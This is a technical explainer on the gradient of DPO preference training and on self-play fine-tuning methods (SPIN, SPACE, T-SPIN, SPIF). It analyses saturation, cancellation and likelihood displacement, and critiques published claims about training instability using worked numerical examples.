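# Sampling positive examples from the current policy in preference training, and the loss of gradient it is meant to prevent

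## Direct preference training and the two factors of its gradient

Direct preference training is a family of methods that adjust a language model using comparisons between answers. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, DPO.

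Each pair of answers contributes a gradient, which determines a small change to the model's parameters. That gradient can shrink to almost nothing, the gradients from many pairs can cancel, or the gradient can stay large but move probability to the wrong answers. One remedy is to sample new good answers from the model as it changes, instead of reusing a fixed set. Whether this helps depends on the cause of the problem. The causes are fairly easy to tell apart because the DPO gradient is a product of two factors.

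### From preference pairs to a loss

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x, called a *policy*. Whole responses have very small probabilities, so practitioners work with logarithms. A log-probability of −60 is a probability of about one in 10²⁶.

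A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt: the *positive*, y⁺, which training should make more likely, and the *negative*, y⁻, which it should make less likely. Many papers call them "chosen" and "rejected". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The positive is a draft apology with a reason and a new deadline, and the negative is advice to blame a lack of time and leave the professor to deal with it.

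Before DPO, the usual way to learn from such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first train a separate network, the reward model, to give positives higher scores than negatives. Then the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses. A penalty keeps the policy close to a *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike what that copy would produce. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

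DPO removes the reward model with a piece of algebra. For any reward function r, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form: its probability for a response is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving that formula for r expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too large to compute. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the standard statistical model of pairwise choice, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards. In that model a judge picks y⁺ over y⁻ with probability σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the difference. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore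 fit the policy to the comparisons directly, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big(\log \sigma(m)\big), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Four numbers per pair are enough: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy.

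The quantity m is the *margin*. Rafailov and colleagues call each of its two terms the implicit reward of a response, so the margin measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the positive than that of the negative, relative to the reference policy. Some writers leave β out of the definition, which makes their margins ten times larger when β = 0.1. Most alternatives to DPO use some margin of this kind. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, compared 33 preference methods and found that ten of them, including DPO, reduce to one algebraic form. This equivalence concerns which responses an objective ranks higher, so the gradients of two equivalent methods may still differ considerably in size.

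### The weight and the direction term

Differentiating the loss with respect to the model's parameters θ gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big(\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}} \cdot \underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^-\mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction term}}\Big)$$

The direction term determines which way the parameters move. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction of parameter change that increases its log-probability fastest. DPO subtracts the negative response's gradient from the positive response's gradient, so whatever the two have in common cancels. The weight determines how far the parameters move for this pair. It equals 1/(1+e^m), where m is the margin, and lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the margin is strongly negative, one half when the margin is zero, about 0.12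 at a margin of 2, and about 0.007 at a margin of 5.

The table works through some invented log-probabilities at β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues.

| Situation | Reference policy: positive, negative | Current policy: positive, negative | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −60, −55 | −60, −55 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Positive rises, negative falls | −60, −55 | −50, −65 | 2 | 0.12 |
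| Both fall | −60, −55 | −70, −85 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Reference strongly favours the negative | −80, −55 | −68, −63 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Much longer training | −60, −55 | −40, −85 | 5 | 0.007 |

If the positive has gained 10 units of log-probability relative to the reference policy and the negative has lost 10, the difference is 20. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives a margin of 2, which reduces the pair's weight in the gradient to about a quarter of its initial value. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising Reddit posts, a difference of 4 would have the same effect.

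The weight in DPO shrinks by design. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder objective that raises the probability of the positive example and lowers that of the negative, with no weight. On the Reddit summaries, it produced long strings of the word "when". They attributed this to lowering probabilities without any limit, and the weight in DPO provides that limit.

### Five failures

*Saturation* is the loss of gradient that occurs when the margin m is large and the weight is therefore near zero. *PairIT* (2026), a paper on improving molecules with transformer models, gives an upper bound on the gradient. If every log-probability gradient has length at most M, the direction term has length at most 2M. The weight is always less than e^(−m), so the gradient of the pair has length at most 2Mβe^(−m). Each unit increase in the margin divides this bound by about 2.7.

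The margin at which learning effectively stops depends on the training run. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, treats learning from a pair as finished once β times the weight falls below a tolerance that represents optimiser noise, learning-rate decay and limited training length. Experiments with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model put this tolerance at about 0.0006. At β = 0.1, Kruzhilov's formula then gives a margin of about 5. This figure is only a rough guide because the tolerance comes from a single set-up. Not every run reaches that point, either. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracked training on four models and two datasets, and found substantial saturation in some model–dataset combinations and little in others.

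Saturation does no harm if the policy has already learned what it can from the pair. It is a failure when the weight becomes small too early. The table shows how this can happen when the reference policy strongly favours the negative. The weight has fallen to 0.12, yet the policy still gives the negative about 150 times the probability of the positive. The margin measures improvement over the reference policy, so it can be large even while the policy still favours the negative. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this failure "premature satisfaction".

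*Cancellation within a pair* arises in the direction term, which subtracts one response's gradient from the other's. If the responses are identical, nothing is left. If they share their first two hundred tokens and then differ in one digit, those two hundred tokens provide no signal. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, illustrate this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. A wrong answer that returns the smallest number differs from the right one in the operation that matters. A wrong answer that finds the largest number but never returns less than zero differs only in the spurious lower bound. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prove more generally that the length of the direction term is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses.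 The constant varies from pair to pair, so the theorem guarantees that the gradient vanishes as the representations converge only if the constant stays bounded.

*Cancellation on average* can occur even when every pair has a nonzero direction term. Cai and colleagues analyse DPO in a simplified model in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and training adjusts one coefficient per feature. At the start of training, every pair has weight one half, so the average update is β/2 times the difference between the average features of the positives and those of the negatives. This update is zero if positives and negatives come from the same distribution.

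The gradients in a batch of 64 pairs still will not sum to exactly zero, and this noise makes the parameters drift. By symmetry, every pair that the drift has given a positive margin has an equally probable mirror image with a negative margin, and the mirror image has the larger weight. The expected gradient therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

This happens when the preference labels carry no information, or when the policy has caught up with the source of its positives. Drawing both responses from one policy is not enough to cause it, because if a competent judge sorts them, the positives are better than the negatives on average and the two distributions differ. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) considers the extreme case in which error dominates a judge's scores, so preferences become random, with even odds, and parameters of zero fit them well.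 Catching up with the source of the positives is the intended end point of self-play fine-tuning, which trains the model to prefer fixed human answers to its own.

A *one-sided gradient* arises when there are no positives. Suppose a policy attempts a hard mathematics problem sixteen times and fails every time. DPO needs a pair, so the problem drops out of training unless someone supplies a correct solution. Other objectives can train without one; KTO, as Gaikwad notes, accepts unpaired positives and negatives. With negatives alone, half of the direction term is missing. The update lowers the probability of the failed answers and so raises the probability of other responses. In the simplest case, with one adjustable score per response, scores rise most for responses that were already likely, and these may well be other wrong answers. The strings of "when" that Rafailov and colleagues obtained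 suggest how badly unrestrained lowering can damage a policy's output, although that experiment included positives, so it is only indirect evidence.

In *likelihood displacement*, the probability of the positive falls during training even as the loss decreases. The gradient has not vanished. In one example in the table, the positive is now about 22,000 times less likely than at the start and the negative has fallen further, yet the margin and the weight are exactly what they would be if the positive had risen. The loss depends only on the margin, so it is the same in both cases. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible answers and a single pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. Any policy that gives the second answer no probability and the first answer some minimises the loss, even if nearly all the probability is on the third, which does not appear in the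 data.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) named the phenomenon and formally defined it as a decrease, over training, in both the loss and the average log-probability of the positives. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the positive, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Both kinds appeared in experiments that trained on one prompt with one-word answers. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, training to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

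### Why "vanishing margin" is ambiguous

In DPO, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half, so a zero margin does not by itself make the gradient zero, as the phrase "vanishing margin" might suggest. The gradient of a zero-margin pair disappears only if the direction term does. This happens when the two responses are identical. Their margin stays at zero and their weight at one half throughout training, but the policy learns nothing from them. A large margin, by contrast, brings the weight close to zero, so even a useful direction term can have almost no effect. Training on pairs the policy has not yet learned addresses this saturation, while choosing responses that differ more addresses cancellation within a pair.

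A gradient may also be small, regardless of the pairs, because the coefficient β, which multiplies the whole expression, is small. In Kruzhilov's runs, the initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. With a small enough β, the policy hardly moves away from the reference policy.

A second confusion comes from the word "margin", which some authors also use for the *quality gap*, meaning how much better the positive is than the negative according to a judge or a reward model. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the quality gap the explicit margin and the margin as defined here the implicit margin, and shows how far the two can diverge. In one example, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's implicit rewards put the correct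 answer ahead by 5.5. With the wrong answer labelled as the positive, the pair has a margin of −5.5 and a weight of 0.996 in DPO, so the labelling error gets almost the largest weight a pair can have. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two quantities in UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, where many pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative quality gap.

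A report that "margins shrank" during training can therefore mean two things. The quality gap may have shrunk, in which case the responses have become about equally good and the labels are harder to trust. Or the DPO margin may have shrunk, which means the gradient weights increased.

### Where the responses come from

A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the current policy, and *off-policy* if it comes from anywhere else, such as a person, another model, or an old checkpoint of the same model. The two responses in a pair can come from different sources, and a response's status can change during training. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference policy generates both responses and people label them. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so these pairs are on-policy at the first step and gradually become off-policy as the policy changes. *Resampling*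 means replacing training responses with new ones from the current policy during training.

Practitioners began with fixed datasets largely because generating text token by token is slow and every new response needs a new label. DPO needs no new responses or labels during training, and it uses less memory than RLHF because it has no reward model. Public datasets of labelled pairs already existed, and Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse them. Where the model that had generated the data was unavailable, they first trained the reference policy on the positives in the dataset, to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and that model. Zeng and colleagues note that DPO can do markedly worse when the dataset covers the possible responses poorly, or when the policy's own output differs from the text in the dataset. They suggest running DPO online to avoid this mismatch.

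## Fixed human positives in self-play fine-tuning

Some training sets contain one good answer per prompt and nothing to compare it with. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that turns such a set into preference pairs. The positive is always the answer in the dataset, and the negative is an answer from the model's previous version, so only the negatives change as the model improves.

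If this training works, the gradient has to fade, because the model's answers come to resemble the positives. Two later papers describe this fading as a flaw that makes training unstable, and propose new losses to avoid it. Their argument applies to a narrower case than they suggest, and the drop in scores they report probably has other causes.

### One iteration of SPIN

SPIN starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which directly raises the probability of the example answers. It then reuses those answers, repeating four steps:

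1. The current model, π_t, generates one answer y⁻ to each prompt.
2. Each y⁻ forms a pair with the dataset's answer y⁺ to the same prompt. The source of an answer decides its label, so SPIN needs no judge, unlike self-rewarding training, in which a model grades its own answers.
3. A copy of π_t, written π, trains on these pairs with π_t as the reference policy.
4. The trained copy becomes π_{t+1} and generates the next set of negatives.

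The loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^-\mid x)}$$

where ℓ can be any convex, decreasing function whose slope at zero is negative. Chen and colleagues trained with the logistic loss, ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), which gives exactly the DPO loss.

The loss in self-play fine-tuning comes from a game between two players. The first player learns a score that is high for dataset answers and low for generated ones. The second changes its distribution to obtain high scores, with a penalty for moving away from π_t, the policy at the start of the round. The second player's best reply has the same exponential form as the optimal policy in DPO. If the score is β log(π/π_t), the best reply is π, so one network can represent both players and one round of training updates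 both.

Replacing the reference policy at each iteration also resets every margin to zero and every weight to one half. This limits saturation, and the experiments suggest that the reset helps. When Chen and colleagues trained for more epochs on the first set of pairs, scores levelled off below those of the second iteration.

Self-play fine-tuning started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the UltraChat200k dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80 in iteration 0, the first, and then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 in the next three. Another epoch of plain SFT instead lowered the average to 57.23. DPO from the same starting model, with about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, reached 61.31.

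In one example, the prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The dataset answer says that it has no current data, but that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The starting model gave percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which it had probably made up. After one iteration, the model dropped the percentages and, like the dataset answer, said that it had no current data.

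The positives in these experiments are only loosely "human", because OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues they come from. The later self-play papers discussed below also use these dialogues. The method would be the same with answers written by people, but the scores measure how well one model learns from another model's text.

### Where the expected gradient is zero

Chen and colleagues prove that if π_t equals π_data, the distribution of the dataset's answers, then π_t minimises the loss, the gradient is zero and the next iteration changes nothing. If the two differ, then for some value of β, π_t does not minimise the loss.

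The first gradient of an iteration helps to explain this result. All weights are one half, so the expected update is β/2 times the average log-probability gradient of the positives minus that of the negatives. At this point the negatives come from the current policy, and the gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples because the probabilities must sum to one. SPIN's expected first step is therefore β/2 times the SFT update, and the negatives add only noise. They begin to affect the expected update once the policy has moved and the stored negatives no longer represent it. Since another epoch of SFT lowered the scores, most of SPIN's benefit presumably comes from those later steps.

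A zero gradient does not yet show that π_t is the only minimum. For that, suppose that π_t equals π_data, so that y⁺ and y⁻ are independent draws from one distribution. For any candidate policy π, the two terms of the margin then have the same average, and the expected margin is zero. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(m) \;\ge\; \ell(\mathbb{E}\,m) \;=\; \ell(0) \;=\; \log 2$$

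The current policy attains this lower bound because all its margins are zero. The logistic loss is strictly convex, so any other policy that attained the bound would also need a zero margin on every pair. The ratio π/π_t would then be the same for every response, and since π and π_t both sum to one, they would be identical. The current policy is therefore the unique minimizer.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and the dataset and the policy both give each one half the time. A quarter of the pairs are then A against A and a quarter are B against B. These have a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whatever the policy does, so they have no influence on it. The remaining pairs are split equally between A against B and B against A. If the policy moves towards A until the A-against-B pairs have a margin of 2, the B-against-A pairs have a margin of −2. Their losses become 0.127 and 2.127, and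 the average loss over all pairs rises from 0.693 to 0.910. The mixed pairs therefore keep the policy from moving towards either answer.

### The "constant objective" argument

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) give the same explanation of why SPIN might become unstable. As the model improves, its answers approach those in the dataset. If the two become identical, both terms of the margin are equal and the loss no longer depends on the policy. Any policy is then optimal, so the loss doesn't keep training from drifting to a bad one.

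A pair of identical responses gives no gradient, but a policy can match a distribution without reproducing the particular answer in the dataset. When answers are a few hundred tokens long, two independent draws from one distribution will almost never coincide unless the prompt leaves very little freedom. A proof in *SPACE* depends on a step from equal distributions to equal responses. Without that step, Jensen's inequality shows that when the distributions match, the expected loss has a single minimum at the current policy.

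The argument would hold for some other losses. With the linear loss ℓ(m) = −m, the expected loss at the match is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal. Chen and colleagues' theorem allows this loss because it requires convexity but not strict convexity. They avoided it in training because it has no lower bound. In *SPACE*, Wang and colleagues write SPIN's objective as the loss of the positive's reward minus the loss of the negative's reward. That objective would also be the same for every policy at the match, whatever the shape of ℓ, but Chen and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the difference between the rewards.

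When the model's distribution matches the dataset's, the expected gradient of the logistic loss is zero and training has reached its intended end. The result may still be disappointing, because the dataset's quality limits the model's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest overcoming it with a target distribution that changes during training.

### The later decline, and what could cause it

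Both critical papers support their diagnosis with new runs of SPIN, in which the average score peaks at iteration 2 and then falls. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent. The papers use different sets of benchmarks, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Paper | Method | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | SPIN | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
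| Wang and colleagues, *SPACE* | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, *SPACE* | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Triplets* | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Triplets* | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Triplets* | T-SPIN without its second comparison | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

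The declines are small, at 0.76 and 0.52 points from peak to last iteration, and the tables give no error estimates. In *SPACE*, much of the movement on Mistral-7B comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where SPIN's scores (38.29, 32.85, 40.26, 34.87 and 34.70) are closer to a zigzag than to a rise and fall. In *Triplets*, SPIN's instruction-following score on the Zephyr model kept improving after iteration 2, from 14.46 to 22.88, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 57.74 to 53.59.

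SPIN also probably had not matched the dataset when its average benchmark score peaked. On Mistral-7B, its best average was less than a point above the starting model's, while SPACE gained four points from the same number of example answers. This evidence is suggestive at most, because benchmark scores do not measure the distance between two distributions, but it makes the decline hard to attribute to a gradient that disappears when the model matches the dataset.

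Noise from finite samples is a more plausible cause. The Jensen argument concerns an average over unlimited pairs, but a real run has one positive and one generated answer for each of 50,000 prompts. Once the policy matches the distribution of the positives, which answer in a pair is labeled positive is random. The same pair with the labels swapped would keep the policy from moving, but it is usually missing from the data, and a model with seven billion parameters can memorize much of the noise. The training loss then falls below log 2 while the expected loss on new pairs rises above it. The method also reuses the same positives in every iteration, so their accidental features are reinforced each time. Measuring the loss on held-out pairs would show whether this is happening.

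The loss penalizes such drift only weakly when β is small. To second order, the expected loss near the match is log 2 plus β²/4 times the variance of log(π/π_t). At β = 0.1, a drift that changes log-probabilities by a standard deviation of 1 raises the expected loss by only 0.0025. Raising β to 5 increases the curvature of the loss at the match by a factor of 2,500.

A small β can cause trouble even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues show that the exact minimum of one iteration with the logistic loss is

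$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, one iteration would land on the data distribution. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the step overshoots by a lot. If the dataset gives A 60% of the time and the policy gives it 50%, the exact minimum of the next iteration gives A a probability of 98%, and the iteration after that moves nearly all the probability to B. In general, each exact iteration multiplies the remaining error in the log-odds by 1 − 1/β, which is −9 at β = 0.1 and 0.8 at β = 5. The data distribution is a fixed point in both cases, but exact iterations approach it only if β is above one half. Actual training uses a low learning rate and stops long before the exact minimum, so the policy will not swing this far, although the loss still pushes it in that direction.

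The original experiments had some protection against both problems. Chen and colleagues cut the peak learning rate to a fifth from iteration 2 onwards and raised β from 0.1 to 5 in iteration 3, because they judged the model close to convergence. From iteration 1 they also trained on the previous iteration's generated answers as well as the new ones, 100,000 in all, whereas the runs in *Triplets* used 50,000 per iteration. The lower learning rate and higher β may partly explain why the original runs did not decline, and the gain of 0.19 points in iteration 3 is what one would expect from a model that hardly changed.

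Another possible cause is likelihood displacement, which can occur before the model matches the dataset. In *SPACE*, Wang and colleagues recorded the implicit rewards of human and generated answers during SPIN's first iteration on Mistral-7B. The margin between them grew as intended, but both rewards fell, with those of the generated answers falling faster. This began while the model still had plenty to learn from the dataset.

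### Classifying each answer separately

SPACE, the method that the paper of that name introduces, replaces the comparison with two classifications. It borrows from noise-contrastive estimation, a technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from artificial noise. The generated answers serve as the noise. With r(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) and one generated answer per dataset answer, the loss is

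$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big(\log\sigma(r(y^+)) + \log\sigma(-r(y^-))\big)$$

The first term is small only if the dataset answer has become more probable since the start of the iteration, and the second is small only if the generated answer has become less probable. Lowering both probabilities is therefore no longer enough to make the loss small.

SPIN and SPACE weight the positive and negative responses differently. Suppose the positive has lost 10 units of log-probability and the negative 30. At β = 0.1, SPIN has a margin of 2 and gives both responses a weight of 0.12. SPACE gives the positive a weight of nearly 1 and the negative a weight of about 10⁻¹³, so its update almost entirely raises the probability of the positive. Wang and colleagues found that on Mistral-7B, the implicit reward of dataset answers rose under SPACE but fell under SPIN.

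When the policy matches the data distribution, however, SPACE's expected gradient is zero, just as SPIN's is. Differentiating the loss gives an update proportional to π_data − π for each response, which is zero when the two are equal. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy that has reached the data distribution stays there. At the start of an iteration, both methods also follow the SFT direction on average, with SPIN's gradient scaled down by the factor β. SPACE's better results therefore cannot come from a gradient that remains after SPIN's vanishes. A more likely explanation is that SPACE stops the positives from losing probability. The exact minimum of its loss is also the data distribution, whereas SPIN overshoots it at a small β.

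Over five iterations on Mistral-7B, SPACE raised the GSM8K score from 37.68 to 46.02 and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 23.63 to 35.90. SPIN ended at 34.70 on GSM8K and 25.73 on IFEval. Of SPACE's scores on the other eight benchmarks, truthfulness rose by nine points and most of the rest changed much less. Generating three or seven answers for each dataset answer made the improvement come sooner but did not increase it. After the first iteration the averages were 51.25 and 51.06, compared with 50.18 for a single generated answer, and after the third all were within a tenth of a point of one another.

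### Comparing with the first model's answers

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third response to each pair: y⁰, an answer that the initial model generated before self-play began. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\big(\ell(\alpha\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \alpha\log\pi(y^-\mid x)) + \eta\,\ell(\alpha\log\pi(y^-\mid x) - \alpha\log\pi(y^0\mid x))\big)$$

The coefficient α has the same role as β in DPO, and η weights the second comparison. Wang and colleagues used α = 1 and set η to 0 in the first iteration and 0.1 afterwards.

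In the second comparison, the positive is the latest model's own answer, y⁻. The method assumes, without checking, that y⁻ is better than y⁰ because later versions of the model write better answers. But y⁻ is also the negative in the first comparison, where the coefficient is ten times larger. On balance, training therefore lowers the probability of y⁻, unless the policy already favors the dataset answer over it by a wide margin.

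Wang and colleagues left the reference policy out of the loss because they wanted the training signal to agree with the probabilities that govern generation. In iteration 1 of SPIN, the dataset answer had a higher implicit reward than the generated answer but a lower log-probability in nearly half of the training examples. In these examples, SPIN had narrowed the log-probability gap relative to the previous model, but the generated answer was still more likely.

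With the reference policy removed, T-SPIN still has a gradient when the policy matches the data, as its designers intended, but that gradient moves the policy away from the data distribution. Suppose the dataset and the policy both give A 80% of the time and B 20%. Pairs with A as the positive and B as the negative are then as common as the reverse. With α = 1, the weight is 0.2 when A is the positive and 0.8 when A is the negative, so the update lowers the probability of A. The first comparison therefore pulls a perfectly matched policy towards equal probabilities. The second comparison also keeps pushing the policy further from the initial model's answers after it matches the data.

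*SPACE*, by Wang and colleagues, describes another remedy with the same trade-off. Alami and colleagues draw the negatives from a geometric mixture of past policies, which changes more slowly than the latest policy and should make training smoother. But as long as older policies contribute to the mixture, the negatives still differ from the dataset answers even when the current policy's answers no longer do, so the comparison keeps changing the policy.

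T-SPIN's scores on Zephyr rose at every iteration. GSM8K went from 25.85 to 40.67 and IFEval from 2.76 to 31.08. In the most informative test, Wang and colleagues set η to 0 throughout, which leaves only the comparison between the dataset answer and the latest generated one. On their diagnosis, this variant should become unstable as the two answers converge. Its average dipped at iteration 1, and some individual benchmarks went up and down, but the average then climbed and was highest in the last iteration, where SPIN was declining. The comparison that this variant omits added about 1.7 points by the end, but something else must have prevented the late decline, possibly the removal of the reference policy or the larger coefficient.

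Wang and colleagues also claim that T-SPIN needs only a quarter of the data. After two iterations with 50,000 dataset answers, it averaged 42.56, against 42.01 for SFT with all 200,000 and 40.65 for SFT with the same 50,000. But the starting model had already gone through SFT on UltraChat200k, so it had seen the whole dataset before T-SPIN began. A similar comparison in *SPACE* avoids this problem because it starts from Mistral-7B, which had not had that training. Self-play with 50,000 dataset answers again gave a better average than SFT with 200,000.

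### Bounded rewards and the collapse of the gradient

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, instead attribute the instability to a reward that can grow without limit. They treat self-play as adversarial imitation learning, a method from robotics in which one learner looks for a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy is then trained to increase that reward. In SPIN, this is the implicit reward β log(π/π_t). The logistic loss doesn't limit its size, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

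Their method, SPIF, adds a penalty on the squared reward, which corresponds to measuring the distance between policy and data with a chi-squared divergence. With equal numbers of dataset and generated answers, the main part of the loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y^+}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)} - \frac1c\Big)^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y^-}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^-\mid x)} + \frac1c\Big)^2$$

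where c is the strength of the penalty. Each dataset answer has a target reward of 1/c and each generated answer a target of −1/c. A further small penalty keeps π close to π_t. If a reward overshoots its target, the gradient reverses, whereas the logistic loss would continue to push in the same direction. The ideal reward for a response is (1/c)(π_data − π_t)/(π_data + π_t), which can never leave the range from −1/c to 1/c. It is zero when the distributions match, because each response then appears equally often with either target. SPIF therefore stops where SPIN stops.

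Li and colleagues compared the methods on three models, with 50,000 UltraChat examples and five random seeds. After three iterations, Qwen3-4B averaged 66.7 across four benchmarks with SPIF, 65.7 with SPACE and 64.8 with SPIN, compared with 64.9 with plain SFT. SPIN's average rose in every iteration on two of the models and fell by less than 0.1 points in the last iteration on the third model. In the other papers, SPIN declined only after three iterations, so these results do not contradict them.

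Under SPIN, the measured gradient norm began near 10⁴ and quickly fell to around 10⁻⁴, while under SPIF it stayed between about 10 and 100. Convergence of the two distributions could hardly produce such a collapse. When the distributions match, the gradients cancel only on average, so a batch of a few dozen different pairs, each with a weight near one half, would leave a gradient far larger than a hundred-millionth of its starting size. Saturation can easily produce the collapse. If the direction term stayed about the same size, a margin of roughly 19 would be enough. SPIN's implicit rewards were also much larger than SPIF's, as this explanation requires. The gradient vanished because the policy had separated the stored pairs almost perfectly, which can happen while its new answers are still quite unlike those in the dataset.

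## Fixed preference pairs: vanishing weights and falling probabilities

Unlike SPIN, the self-play method, which generates new negatives in every round, ordinary DPO training keeps the same pairs and reference policy throughout. This can go wrong in two ways. A pair's weight can shrink to almost nothing, sometimes before the policy makes the positive more likely than the negative. The positive can also lose probability while the weight is still large, because the update that lowers the negative's probability also lowers the positive's.

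### Pairs that stop contributing

A pair's weight depends only on its own margin, so some pairs in a dataset lose their weight sooner than others. Suppose a batch has 64 pairs, of which 60 have reached a margin of 5 and four are still at −1. The weights are about 0.007 and 0.73 respectively, so the four unlearned pairs supply 88% of the total weight. This is efficient if those pairs are difficult but correctly labelled, but harmful if they are mislabelled, which is a common reason for a margin to stay negative.

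The set of pairs that still matter also changes during training. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They scored every pair at steps 50, 150 and 250 with

$$U = \frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon}, \qquad p = \sigma(m)$$

The score is the squared slope of the loss divided by the sum of its curvature and a small constant ε, which keeps the denominator away from zero. It is high when the policy confidently puts a pair in the wrong order, and near zero when the policy has learned the pair. The rank correlation between the early and late scores was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Many of the most useful pairs at step 50 were therefore no longer among the most useful at step 250.

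Even with the curvature in its denominator, U falls as the margin grows for any value of ε, so it ranks the pairs exactly as the DPO weight would. The training used a different loss, which classifies each response separately, so the figure may not carry over to DPO. Every margin also starts at zero, so the order at step 50 may partly reflect small, noisy differences, which would lower its correlation with any later order. The correlation also measures only how the order changed, not how many pairs had lost their gradient.

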